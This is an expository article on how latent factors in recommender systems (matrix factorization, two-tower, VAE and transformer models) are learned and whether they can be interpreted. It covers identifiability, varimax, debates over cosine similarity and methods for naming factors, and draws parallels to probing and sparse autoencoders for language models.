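# Interpreting latent factors in recommender systems, and what it teaches about interpreting language models

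## How recommender systems turn people and items into vectors

A recommender system is software that picks, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few films, songs or products a person will probably want. Many of these systems describe each person and each item by a short list of numbers, called latent factors, which a computer learns from records of past behaviour. Nobody labels the individual factors, and researchers have tried for some twenty years to work out what, if anything, each one means. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute with long lists of numbers that are also learned and unlabelled, so the people who study them face a similar problem.

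Some recommenders can be built with numbers that have defined meanings. The internet radio service Pandora employed trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, using a form that defined what each score meant. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) contrast this approach with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people and uses no descriptions of the items. Collaborative filtering is usually more accurate and works the same way for films as for shoes, but it does badly with a new film that nobody has rated. The numbers it produces also come without definitions.

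### The table of users and items

The starting data is a table with one row per user and one column per item. The best-known example comes from the film company Netflix. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, counted 480,189 users and 17,770 films in it, or about 8.5 billion cells. Only 100,480,507 of them hold a rating from one to five stars. The other 98.8% are empty because the average user had rated only 209 films.

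The filled cells are also very unevenly spread. Almost half of the users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings. The numbers a system learns for *Miss Congeniality* are therefore based on a great deal of evidence, but its numbers for the least-rated film are close to a guess, so interpretations of them are less reliable.

Star ratings are explicit feedback, in which people state what they think. Most services have far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing times, which is harder to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, uses four weeks of records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. A household that never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and six hours of viewing may mean that someone fell asleep with the television on. Hu and colleagues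 therefore split each cell into a preference (1 if the household watched the programme at all, otherwise 0) and a confidence that grows with the amount of viewing.

They then ranked all programmes for each household, leaving out those it had already seen, and checked the positions of the ones it watched the following week. With 100 factors, the average position was 8.56% of the way down the list, compared with 10.49% without the confidence weights and 13.40% when they treated viewing amounts as ratings. Even with the better method, a factor learned from viewing records can reflect the television schedule as well as taste.

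### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization is the standard way to fill in the empty cells. It gives each user u a vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers in the systems that Koren and colleagues describe. Each vector is called an embedding, and each position in it is one latent factor. The predicted score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

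predicted score = pᵤ · qᵢ

To find the vectors, the computer looks for values that make the following sum, taken over the known cells only, as small as possible:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖²)

Here rᵤᵢ is the actual rating. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second, weighted by the constant λ, penalizes large values. Without this penalty, a model with so many free numbers and so few filled cells could match the known ratings almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly. For implicit feedback, Hu and colleagues summed over every cell, including the empty ones, and multiplied each squared error by the cell's confidence.

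In practice, the dot product only has to account for part of the rating. Koren and colleagues give the example of a critical viewer, Joe, and the film *Titanic*. If the average rating over all films is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, then 3.9 stars is a sensible first estimate before considering Joe's tastes. The factors describe only the difference between this estimate and Joe's actual rating.

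A toy example has three films and two users, Ana with the vector (1.0, 0.5) and Ben with (−0.5, 1.0). Each score is the number of stars above or below the first estimate.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Film B | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Film C | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.25 |

Ana's score for film A is 1.0 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4. The system would recommend film A to Ana and film B to Ben. Ana's score for film C is zero because the two factors cancel out (0.5 − 0.5), not because she has no opinion on either factor.

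Suppose that Ana watches film C and rates it one star above the first estimate. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1. Stochastic gradient descent, a common training method, moves film C's vector slightly towards Ana's and Ana's towards film C's, while the penalty shrinks both slightly. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, film C moves to (0.595, −0.94) and Ana to (1.04, 0.395), and the predicted score rises from 0 to about 0.25. Ben's predicted score for film C also changes, from −1.25 to −1.24, because film C's vector has changed. Training repeats this correction many times over all the known ratings.

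Nobody specifies what factor 1 represents. Other pairs of columns would produce exactly the same six scores, so even if film A is full of car chases, that isn't enough to justify calling factor 1 "action". Koren and colleagues expected that in real data some factors might capture something obvious, such as comedy versus drama, while others might be "completely uninterpretable".

Matrix factorization became the standard method through a contest. In October 2006 Netflix released its table of ratings and offered $1 million to the first team that could cut the prediction error of its own system by 10%. The measure was root mean squared error, roughly how many stars a prediction typically missed by, and the target was to lower it from 0.9525 to 0.8572. An independent contestant who went by Simon Funk published a factorization method and a simple algorithm for it. His score, which Feuerverger and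 colleagues report as 0.8914, was about 6% better than Netflix's own on the same ratings.

More than 40,000 teams entered the competition, and in September 2009 Netflix awarded the prize to a group that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky. The winning entry combined several models. The entries that had won Koren and colleagues earlier yearly prizes blended more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of factorization. Feuerverger and colleagues judged factorization to be arguably the most effective single method, and Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, describe it as having become a first choice in the field.

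The contest rules allowed teams to use outside film databases, but none of the top teams ended up using any. Some had tried, and the extra information did not improve their predictions. Feuerverger and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the ratings were plentiful enough to stand in for it. If so, the learned vectors already contained much of what a film database records. That information could still be spread across fifty factors, with no single factor that corresponds to "horror".

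### Later models

Most newer recommenders keep the dot product but produce the vectors differently. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) treats matrix factorization and its best-known neural successor as two cases of one model. Matrix factorization looks up a stored vector for each user and item, while the neural version computes the vector from the available information.

That successor is the two-tower model. One neural network, the user tower, turns a person's recent history, context and perhaps demographics into a vector. A second network, the item tower, does the same for an item's description and identity. *BACH* (2026) notes that a service can compute all the item vectors in advance, so when a user arrives it only has to run the user tower and search for the items with the largest dot products. Two-tower models are still widely used to search large catalogues,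 according to *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026).

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) applies one to a user's entire row of clicks. In its model, Mult-VAE, an encoder compresses the row to 200 numbers and a decoder expands these into a probability for every item in the catalogue. The model is "variational" because the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each of the 200 numbers, and a penalty pulls the resulting distributions towards a standard bell curve. With a linear decoder and a squared-error objective, the model reduces to ordinary matrix factorization.

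Liang and colleagues tested it on tables with 0.14% to 0.69% of their cells filled. On the film dataset MovieLens-20M, it reached a recall of 0.395, against 0.360 for matrix factorization. Recall here is roughly the share of a user's held-back films that appear among the top 20 recommendations. The result has held up fairly well in a field that has had trouble with reproducibility. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) reports a successful reproduction on two of the three datasets.

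All of these models can ignore the order of events. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, take it into account. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a transformer that processes a user's history as a sequence and learns to predict the next item. Each position starts as the embedding of one item plus an embedding of its place in the sequence. Layers of "attention" then mix in information from earlier positions, using weights that depend on the items involved. The vector at the last position serves as the user's vector, and its dot product with each item's embedding gives that item's score. Kang and McAuley also tried adding a separately stored vector for each user, but this did not improve the results.

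BERT4Rec (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) learns by filling in blanks. Training hides random items in a person's history, and the model predicts them from the items on both sides. To get a recommendation, one puts a blank at the end of the history. Sun and colleagues found that BERT4Rec outperformed SASRec, but later papers reported conflicting results. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) traces much of the conflict to training time. It found that BERT4Rec matches the best models only when trained for long enough.

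### What happens inside a language model

SASRec is nearly a small language model with items in place of words. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most language models learn by predicting the next token. Each token starts as an embedding. Each layer of the network then revises the vector at every position, and these intermediate vectors are the model's internal activations. The model computes its activations afresh for every text, while its weights stay fixed after training. A large model has dozens of layers, and each vector has thousands of entries.

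Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector. This is called a residual connection. SASRec uses it too; Kang and McAuley included it to preserve information about the most recent item as the layers mix items together. At the end, the model compares the last vector with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, usually by dot product, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. This step has the same form as the calculation of Ana's score for film A.

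Researchers have three main tools for studying activations, and all three can also be used on a recommender's embeddings. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the vectors. To test whether activations encode that a text is in French, researchers collect activations h from French and non-French texts and fit a vector w and a number b so that σ(w · h + b) is near 1 for French texts and near 0 for the others. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe works on texts it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

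A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

encode: f = ReLU(E h + b)

decode: ĥ = D f + c

minimise: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned vectors. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f usually has many more entries than h, but the penalty λ Σⱼ fⱼ grows with each non-zero entry, so nearly all of them are zero for any one text. (The columns of D have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D.) Column j of D, together with its activation fⱼ, is one feature. A person, or now often another language model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a name for it. Researchers hope that many features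 will be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one concept. Researchers have since trained SAEs on recommender embeddings too.

Steering changes a model's internal state to see how its output changes. It replaces h with h + s·d, where d is a direction, such as a feature from an SAE or the vector w from a probe, and s sets the strength of the change. The rest of the model then runs as usual. If adding the supposed "French" direction makes the model answer in French, that is evidence that the direction affects the language of the output, which a probe could not have shown. The equivalent in a recommender is to change one number in Ana's vector and see which films move up the list.

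Each of these tools can produce a convincing label, but the labels may disagree. A probe may accurately predict from a film's vector whether it is a horror film, even though no single factor tracks horror. A feature may be active only on horror films, yet increasing it may not change the recommendations. It therefore takes care to decide when we can say that a learned number means something. Recommenders are well suited to studying this question because the models are small, the items are familiar and researchers have worked on it since the Netflix Prize. It is harder to determine whether the answer also holds for language models.

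## Why a single latent factor has no fixed meaning

In every matrix factorization, as in the example of Ana and Ben, different factor columns can give the same scores, which limits what anyone can infer from a single column. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely. A recommender's predicted scores can be identifiable even when its factors are not.

*A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which a hidden quantity H with variance σ² drives two measurements, Y₁ = aH and Y₂ = bH. The variances and covariance of the measurements depend only on the products a²σ², b²σ² and abσ². Halving a and b while doubling σ leaves all three unchanged. The data can therefore determine aσ and bσ but not a by itself, no matter how many measurements someone collects. The paper calls a change that the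 data cannot reveal a "gauge", a term that also appears in the debate about recommenders below.

### Changing every vector without changing a score

Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix A⁻¹ can undo. Replace every item vector q by Aq and every user vector p by A⁻ᵀp, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀp) · (Aq) = pᵀA⁻¹Aq = pᵀq = p · q

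The two matrices cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does the error on every known rating. Both versions therefore fit the ratings equally well, however many there are.

A rotation by 45 degrees is a simple case, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself.

| | Original | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Item 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
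| Item 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Score for item 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for item 2 | 1 | 1 |

Before the rotation, the user cares mostly about factor 1, and item 1 contains only that factor. After the rotation, the user cares mostly about factor 2, and item 1 is an equal mix of the two factors, but the recommendations are the same.

Distances and angles also have no fixed meaning when A can be any invertible matrix. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (Stark, 2015) shows this with two users who look almost identical, say (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). If we multiply every user's second number by 1,000 and divide every item's second number by 1,000, the two users become (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are nearly at right angles, but their predicted ratings don't change.

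Two sets of 50-factor vectors that give identical scores for every user and item can differ only by an invertible linear transformation, provided that fewer factors couldn't produce the same scores. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves a similar result for neural models that turn dot products into probabilities. Under its assumptions, if two models have the same output probabilities, their embeddings are invertible linear transformations of each other. If the probabilities are only approximately equal, the guarantee depends on how you measure the difference.

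### What each training choice fixes

Real systems train with penalties and constraints as well as prediction error. These rule out some of the equivalent solutions, and how many remain depends on which penalties and constraints are used.

| Training choice | Changes that leave the solution equally good |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Any invertible matrix |
| Penalty on the predicted scores only | Any invertible matrix |
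| Separate squared penalties on user and item vectors | Rotations and reflections |
| Unequal penalties, one per factor | Sign flips |
| No negative numbers, with widely scattered vectors | Reordering and rescaling of factors |
| Independent, heavy-tailed factors | Reordering and sign flips |

The first three rows follow from *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019), which analyses the linear autoencoder, a close relative of matrix factorization. A penalty on the predicted scores depends only on the product of the user and item vectors, which A does not change. Separate penalties on the user and item vectors also depend on how scale is divided between them. Suppose one factor contributes 1 to the penalty on users and 1 to the penalty on items. Doubling the user numbers and halving the item numbers changes the total from 2 to 4.25, so training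 settles on one scale. A rotation, however, does not change the length of any vector, so it leaves the penalties unchanged. The standard objective in the previous section has separate penalties, so it fixes the scale of the factors but not their axes.

A penalty's contribution is easy to overlook. Kunin and colleagues began their work after an earlier paper reported a theorem that a plain linear autoencoder reveals the principal directions of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. They read the code and found that it included the usual squared penalties, which made the directions recoverable. The earlier author retracted the theorem.

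Recovering those directions takes one more step, the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes a table as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and the diagonal matrix S lists the factors' strengths in descending order. The first factor accounts for as much of the table as one factor can, the second for as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. If no two strengths are equal, the factors are fixed except for their signs. But using the SVD is a convention, because other factorizations give the same prediction error. *GenZ* (2025), which fits film embeddings to the Netflix Prize data, writes the best solutions as US^αR for one side and RᵀS^(1−α)Vᵀ for the other. Here R is any rotation, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the strengths are divided between the two sides.

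Training can also produce ordered axes directly. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each factor its own penalty weight, so that the strongest direction ends up on the factor with the lightest penalty. They proved that the best solution then has the same ordered axes as SVD. Gradient descent quickly finds the right subspace, meaning the right set of directions taken together, but turns very slowly towards the right axes within it, and more slowly still when there are more factors. The training and validation errors barely reflect this, so a model can look finished while its axes are still turning. Bao and colleagues found an update rule that speeds up the turning, but even perfect convergence only gives the directions of greatest variation. People's concepts need not lie along those directions or be perpendicular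 to one another.

Non-negative factorization allows no numbers below zero, which fits the idea that a film contains either some amount of horror or none. This rules out the 45-degree rotation above, because item 2 would get −0.71. But if every vector lies well inside the positive region, smaller rotations are still possible. For example, a user at (2, 1) and items at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) can all be rotated by ten degrees without any number becoming negative.

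A nonnegative factorization can be unique only if some vectors lie at the edges of the nonnegative region, where at least one factor is zero. The oldest condition of this kind, separability, requires each factor to have at least one vector that contains only that factor. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both the row and column vectors as rather strong and says that most datasets do not satisfy it. A weaker condition requires only that the vectors spread out enough to enclose a cone that touches every face of the nonnegative region. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports that if both the row and column vectors meet this condition, the solution is unique up to the order and scale of the factors. *Clustered Embedding Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) applies the same condition to recommender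 embeddings.

The leftover scale still matters for interpretation because, as Stark points out, rescaling can turn a user who is almost entirely factor 1 into one who is almost entirely another factor. With two factors, dividing every user's first number by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 turns (1, 0.1) into (0.1, 1). It therefore makes sense to compare two users on factor 1, but not to compare one user's factor 1 with the same user's factor 2, unless something else fixes the units.

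### Factor analysis and varimax

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1930s. Factor analysis explains people's results on many tests by a few hidden abilities. For a set of exams, these might be linguistic and mathematical ability, but a rotation turns them into two blends that fit the results equally well. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces the long argument that followed. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proved that if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every rotation fits equally well. Textbooks still include this result, along with the observation that rotating the factors often makes them easier to interpret.

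The choice of rotation has misled people. Several research groups studying cultural differences between countries rotated their factors in different ways and invented new names for them. A later comparison showed that their unrotated results were rather similar.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the most zeros, which he called simple structure. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, turns a similar idea into a calculation. If the factor columns are perpendicular and have length 1, varimax rotates them to maximize the sum of the fourth powers of all the entries. For the two items (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 2. After the 45-degree rotation, all four entries are ±0.71 and each contributes 0.25, so the sum drops to 1 and the original axes are the better choice under varimax.

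Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax rotation can recover the factors that generated the data, not just make them tidier. Their argument uses a theorem of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell: among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points, so the true axes can't be identified from its shape. If the factors are instead usually near zero and occasionally large, the points form a cross whose arms lie along the true axes.

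Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds those axes, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A sparse factor meets the second condition if it equals zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) and has a finite fourth moment. They illustrate the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 102,660 words. Plots of the principal components against each other show streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lines the streaks up with the axes.

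Recommender data probably meet the sparsity condition better than the independence condition. Most people have no strong feelings about most niches, but somebody who loves horror is presumably more likely than average to enjoy thrillers. Varimax returns a rotation whether or not the data meet these conditions. Thurstone checked by plotting each pair of factors and looking for streaks before interpreting them, which would work just as well on film embeddings. The data requirements also grow quickly as the factors get closer to Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), the number of observations that guarantees success contains a term proportional to 1/(kurtosis − 3)². Factors whose kurtosis is ten times closer to 3 could therefore need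 a hundred times as much data, although it is unclear whether the bound is tight. Without an assumption of this kind, the data cannot determine the rotation, and an impossibility theorem for disentanglement extends this result to nonlinear models.

### When similarity is arbitrary too

Many practitioners never look at individual factors. They measure how similar items are, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it, so it might seem to avoid the problem.

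*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosine similarity of embeddings often doesn't measure similarity. The paper compares separate penalties on the user and item factors with a single penalty on the product of the two matrices. Under the product penalty, one can multiply the user factors by any invertible diagonal matrix D and the item factors by D⁻¹, which can stretch some factors and shrink others. The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but the cosines can change.

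An example with two items and one user shows why a single latent factor has no fixed meaning. The user's vector starts as (2, 1). Each version of the example rescales the items' first number and adjusts the user's first number so that the predicted ratings stay the same.

| Items' first number | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 3 and 2 | 0.71 |
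| Multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0.67, 1) | 3 and 2 | 0.95 |
| Divided by 3 | (0.33, 1) | (0.33, 0) | (6, 1) | 3 and 2 | 0.32 |

The most extreme result is for a full-rank model, which has as many factors as items. One choice of D makes the item matrix equal to V, the matrix of singular vectors from the SVD. Because the model is full-rank, V is square and its rows are perpendicular, so the cosine between any two different items is zero. Each item is similar only to itself, even though the model's recommendations may be good. Another choice of D makes the similarities between users the same as in the raw data, so they reflect nothing the model learned about which users are alike.

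Real film services use fewer factors than films, so Steck and colleagues also tested a compressed model. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items, and assigned the items to five clusters, so they knew which items belonged together. Some items were far more popular than others, and each user favoured some clusters. They trained models with 50 factors and plotted the item similarities for three moderate choices of D under the product penalty, and for the single solution under separate penalties. The clusters are much clearer in some of the four plots than in others.

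The comparison is visual and uses artificial data, so it doesn't show how often a real service gets misleading similarities. A real training run also ends at one particular D, which may be a sensible one. But the product penalty is a realistic choice. Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with it predicted held-out data better than models trained with separate penalties. In linear models, it is also equivalent to randomly hiding inputs during training, a common technique in deep learning.

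Separate penalties give unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether these are the best measure of similarity. Stark had already given a reason to doubt it. Two penalties can each produce a unique answer, and the answers can differ on which users are close, so a unique cosine may still reflect the penalty more than the users.

### Two replies from 2026

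*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to how the vectors are trained. If every item vector must have length 1 throughout training, stretching a factor usually violates that constraint, so D can no longer be chosen freely. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't solve the problem, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues had also listed training for cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

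Bouhsine's proof that the rule eliminates D has a gap. Bouhsine assumes that rescaling factors can preserve an item's length only if the item is zero on every rescaled factor, but stretching one factor can offset shrinking another. For example, the items (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have length 1. Multiplying the first factor by 0.707 and the second by 1.374 turns them into (0.566, 0.825) and (0.566, −0.825), which also have length 1, but changes the cosine between them from 0.28 to −0.36. Every score stays the same if the users' factors are divided by the same numbers, which Bouhsine's rule allows because it leaves the users' lengths free.

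A large catalogue closes the gap, because one matrix would have to preserve the length of every item vector at once. With 50 factors, 1,275 items in sufficiently varied positions rule out every matrix except rotations and reflections. The reply therefore works for cosine similarity in ordinary systems, but it doesn't give individual factors a fixed meaning, since any rotation keeps every vector at length 1.

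Normalization also changes what the model can learn. A vector's length often carries information about popularity, and the evidence on whether to discard it is mixed. *Adap-τ* (2023) shows that the vectors of popular items grow longer during training, which worsens the bias towards those items, and that normalization improved recommendations. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, found that normalizing only one side gave better recommendations than normalizing both. These results are compatible, because normalizing both sides can remove too much information even if some normalization is better than none.

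Many systems normalize vectors only inside the loss function, so the stored vectors can still grow. *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering* (Loveland, Ju and colleagues, 2025) studies losses that depend only on angles. Weight decay, a separate penalty on vector length, still encoded each item's popularity in the length of its vector, and accuracy depended on this. With too little weight decay, one of the newer angle-based methods was less accurate than an older dot-product method on two datasets. An analyst who looks only at the angles in such a model may therefore miss part of what makes it accurate.

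The second reply is broader. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) recommends either relying on quantities that stay the same under any change of basis, or stating a standard set of coordinates and using it consistently. Cain multiplied the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the next layer, which left the predictions unchanged. But on handwritten digits, the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average, and only roughly eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest. On the photo dataset CIFAR-10, a stronger distortion gave more than a third of the images a new nearest neighbour.

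Cain inserted these matrices by hand, so the experiment confirms the algebra but does not show that separate training runs differ by as much. It also covers only one layer of small networks, where the next step is linear. Many other layers apply a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately, so most rotations there would change the output. Cain notes that residual connections and normalization layers may restrict the choice further in large transformers. Coordinates in some parts of a language model can therefore be less arbitrary than those in matrix factorization.

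To get standard coordinates, Cain suggests whitening the vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. Cosines after whitening are the same whichever equivalent version of the model one starts from, but they aren't necessarily sensible. In the digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening gives the weakest direction, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as the strongest. Whitening the item vectors in the full-rank model of Steck and colleagues produces exactly the solution in which every item is similar only to itself.

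### What survives a change of basis

Cain's other recommendation, to use invariant quantities, is sounder. Predicted scores are the same for every choice of A, as derived above, and so is each user's ranking of the items. Steck and colleagues use this in another of their remedies, which is to compare users by their full lists of predicted scores instead of by their factors. The cosines between those lists don't depend on A either.

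Changing the basis also preserves the subspace of predictions the model can make. In a model with 50 factors and 10,000 films, each user's predictions form a list of 10,000 numbers, but the model can produce only lists that combine 50 basic patterns. A new basis uses 50 different patterns to generate the same set of lists. It also preserves simple relations between vectors, such as one film lying exactly halfway between two others.

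So does whatever a linear probe can decode. If a probe with weights w detects horror films from their vectors q, then a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same answers on the transformed vectors:

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Aq) = w · q

The best accuracy a probe can achieve is therefore exactly the same in every version if it is trained without a penalty on its weights. With a penalty, training on the stretched version may produce a slightly different probe. But the angle between two probe directions, or between two features of a sparse autoencoder, can differ between versions. Cain shows that the angles between feature directions change with the basis just as those between items do.

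In *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, Papageorgiou (2026) similarly recommends interpreting the predictions and structural relationships of prediction models that embed categories, but not their coordinate values. The paper uses healthcare data as its test case. For a recommender, the claim that a linear probe can detect horror films from the vectors applies to every equivalent version of the model, whereas the claim that factor 17 is horror applies to only one version and needs a reason why the axes should lie where they do.

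## Giving latent factors human names

A factor can get a name such as "horror" in two ways. One is to train the model first and then look for words that describe its factors. This leaves the recommendations unchanged, but some factors may not fit any word. The other is to choose the concepts in advance and train the model so that its factors match them. Every factor then has a name, but the recommendations may be less accurate, and a factor may still differ from what people mean by the word.

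In both cases, the statement "factor 17 is horror" could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What it says about factor 17 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Horror films have higher values on average | Values of films that played no part in choosing the name |
| Sufficient description | Knowing how much horror a film contains is enough to work out its value | Accurate predictions of the value across the whole catalogue |
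| Cause | Raising a user's value moves horror films up the list | A calculation or experiment that changes the factor |

These claims can differ widely. If a film's amount of horror and its value on factor 17 have a correlation of 0.5, horror accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the factor, and the other three quarters also affects the recommender's scores. The causal claim is easy to check in matrix factorization, because adding 1 to a user's value on a factor changes each film's score by that film's value on the factor. In most other models, checking it requires an experiment.

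### Reading the ends of an axis

The simplest way to name a factor is to sort the films by it and look at both ends. Koren and colleagues did this with two factors from the Netflix data and plotted selected films on a map. One axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to mainstream ones. Anyone who knows the films can read the map easily, but it doesn't show whether a second person would choose the same names, or whether the names suit the thousands of films not on it.

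Kunkel, Loepp and Ziegler (2018), in *Understanding Latent Factors Using a GWAP*, asked other people to name the factors by playing a game (a GWAP is a "game with a purpose"). They trained ten factors on MovieLens-20M and chose 25 sample films for each from the top quarter of its values. To select the films, they used a score that weighted popularity at 0.4, a high value on the factor at 0.3 and neutral values on the other factors at 0.3. Two players who could not communicate saw three of the 25 films, with posters and plot descriptions, and typed words until both had entered the same one.

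The 84 players made 5,741 guesses and agreed 545 times, mostly on genre words. "Action" was the most common match for six of the ten factors. Kunkel and colleagues still found the descriptions of different factors very dissimilar, with an average cosine of 0.09. But their calculation gives little weight to words that players used for many factors, so it makes the descriptions look more distinct than they would to a reader. Players guessed "dog" for one factor, apparently because of the posters on display. Players gave an average answer of 2.74 out of 5 when asked whether they understood why the films appeared together.

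The game shows that strangers can often find a common word for three well-known films. Nobody compared the words with films outside the samples, so even the correlation claim remains untested.

### Predicting the factors from known attributes

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, came closer to testing whether a description is sufficient. Their method has three steps:

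1. Collect known attributes of each film, such as its genre, director and plot keywords. For each factor j, train a predictor fⱼ that estimates a film's value from its attributes aᵢ.
2. Put these estimates into the recommender in place of the real values and keep the users' numbers as they were. The result is a "shadow model" whose score for user u and film i is Σⱼ pᵤⱼ fⱼ(aᵢ).
3. Measure each attribute's influence on a recommendation. To do this, replace the attribute with one from a randomly drawn film, keep the other attributes fixed, and average the change in the score.

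Ana's vector is (1.0, 0.5), and film A's real score for her is 1.4. If the predictors estimate film A's factors as (1.1, 0.4), its shadow score is 1.3. Without the attribute "action", they would estimate (−0.1, 0.4), and the shadow score would be 0.1. If a quarter of all films are action films, replacing film A's value for "action" with that of a random film gives 1.3 a quarter of the time and 0.1 otherwise, which averages 0.4. The influence of "action" is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9 stars.

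Datta and colleagues tried linear predictors and decision trees, which reach an estimate through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees were better at predicting the factors and much better at reproducing the recommender's ratings. But it follows from the previous section that a tree fitted to each factor separately may use different questions after the factors are rotated, so the influences can depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. With ordinary linear regression, rotating the factors leaves the shadow model's ratings unchanged.

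Datta and colleagues simulated users whose tastes depended on known attributes, instead of running a user study, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the method recovered those tastes. With three taste profiles and three factors, the score was 0.75 for the true tastes, 0.51 for partly scrambled ones and 0 for random ones. With ten profiles and 15 factors, the true tastes scored 0.22 and the partly scrambled ones 0.19, so the method barely distinguished them. The method worked perfectly on a factorization that Datta and colleagues built by hand to encode the tastes, which suggests that some of the error came from training the recommender.

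The influences also describe only the shadow model. The real recommender never receives a film's genre, so relabelling film A in the database would not change Ana's recommendations.

### Finding a direction for "funny"

One can also start with a word and search the embeddings for a direction that matches it. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) does this for "soft attributes" such as "funny" or "violent", for which no official list exists. It uses concept activation vectors, the directions w learned by probes, so the method doesn't depend on the axes.

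The examples come from tags that users typed. The films a user tagged "funny" are positive examples, and that user's other tagged films are negative ones. An ordinary classifier treats any disagreement between users as error. Göpfert and colleagues also trained a ranking version, which requires only that each user's "funny" films score higher than that user's other tagged films. This allows two people to agree on which film is funnier but disagree on how funny a film has to be to deserve the tag.

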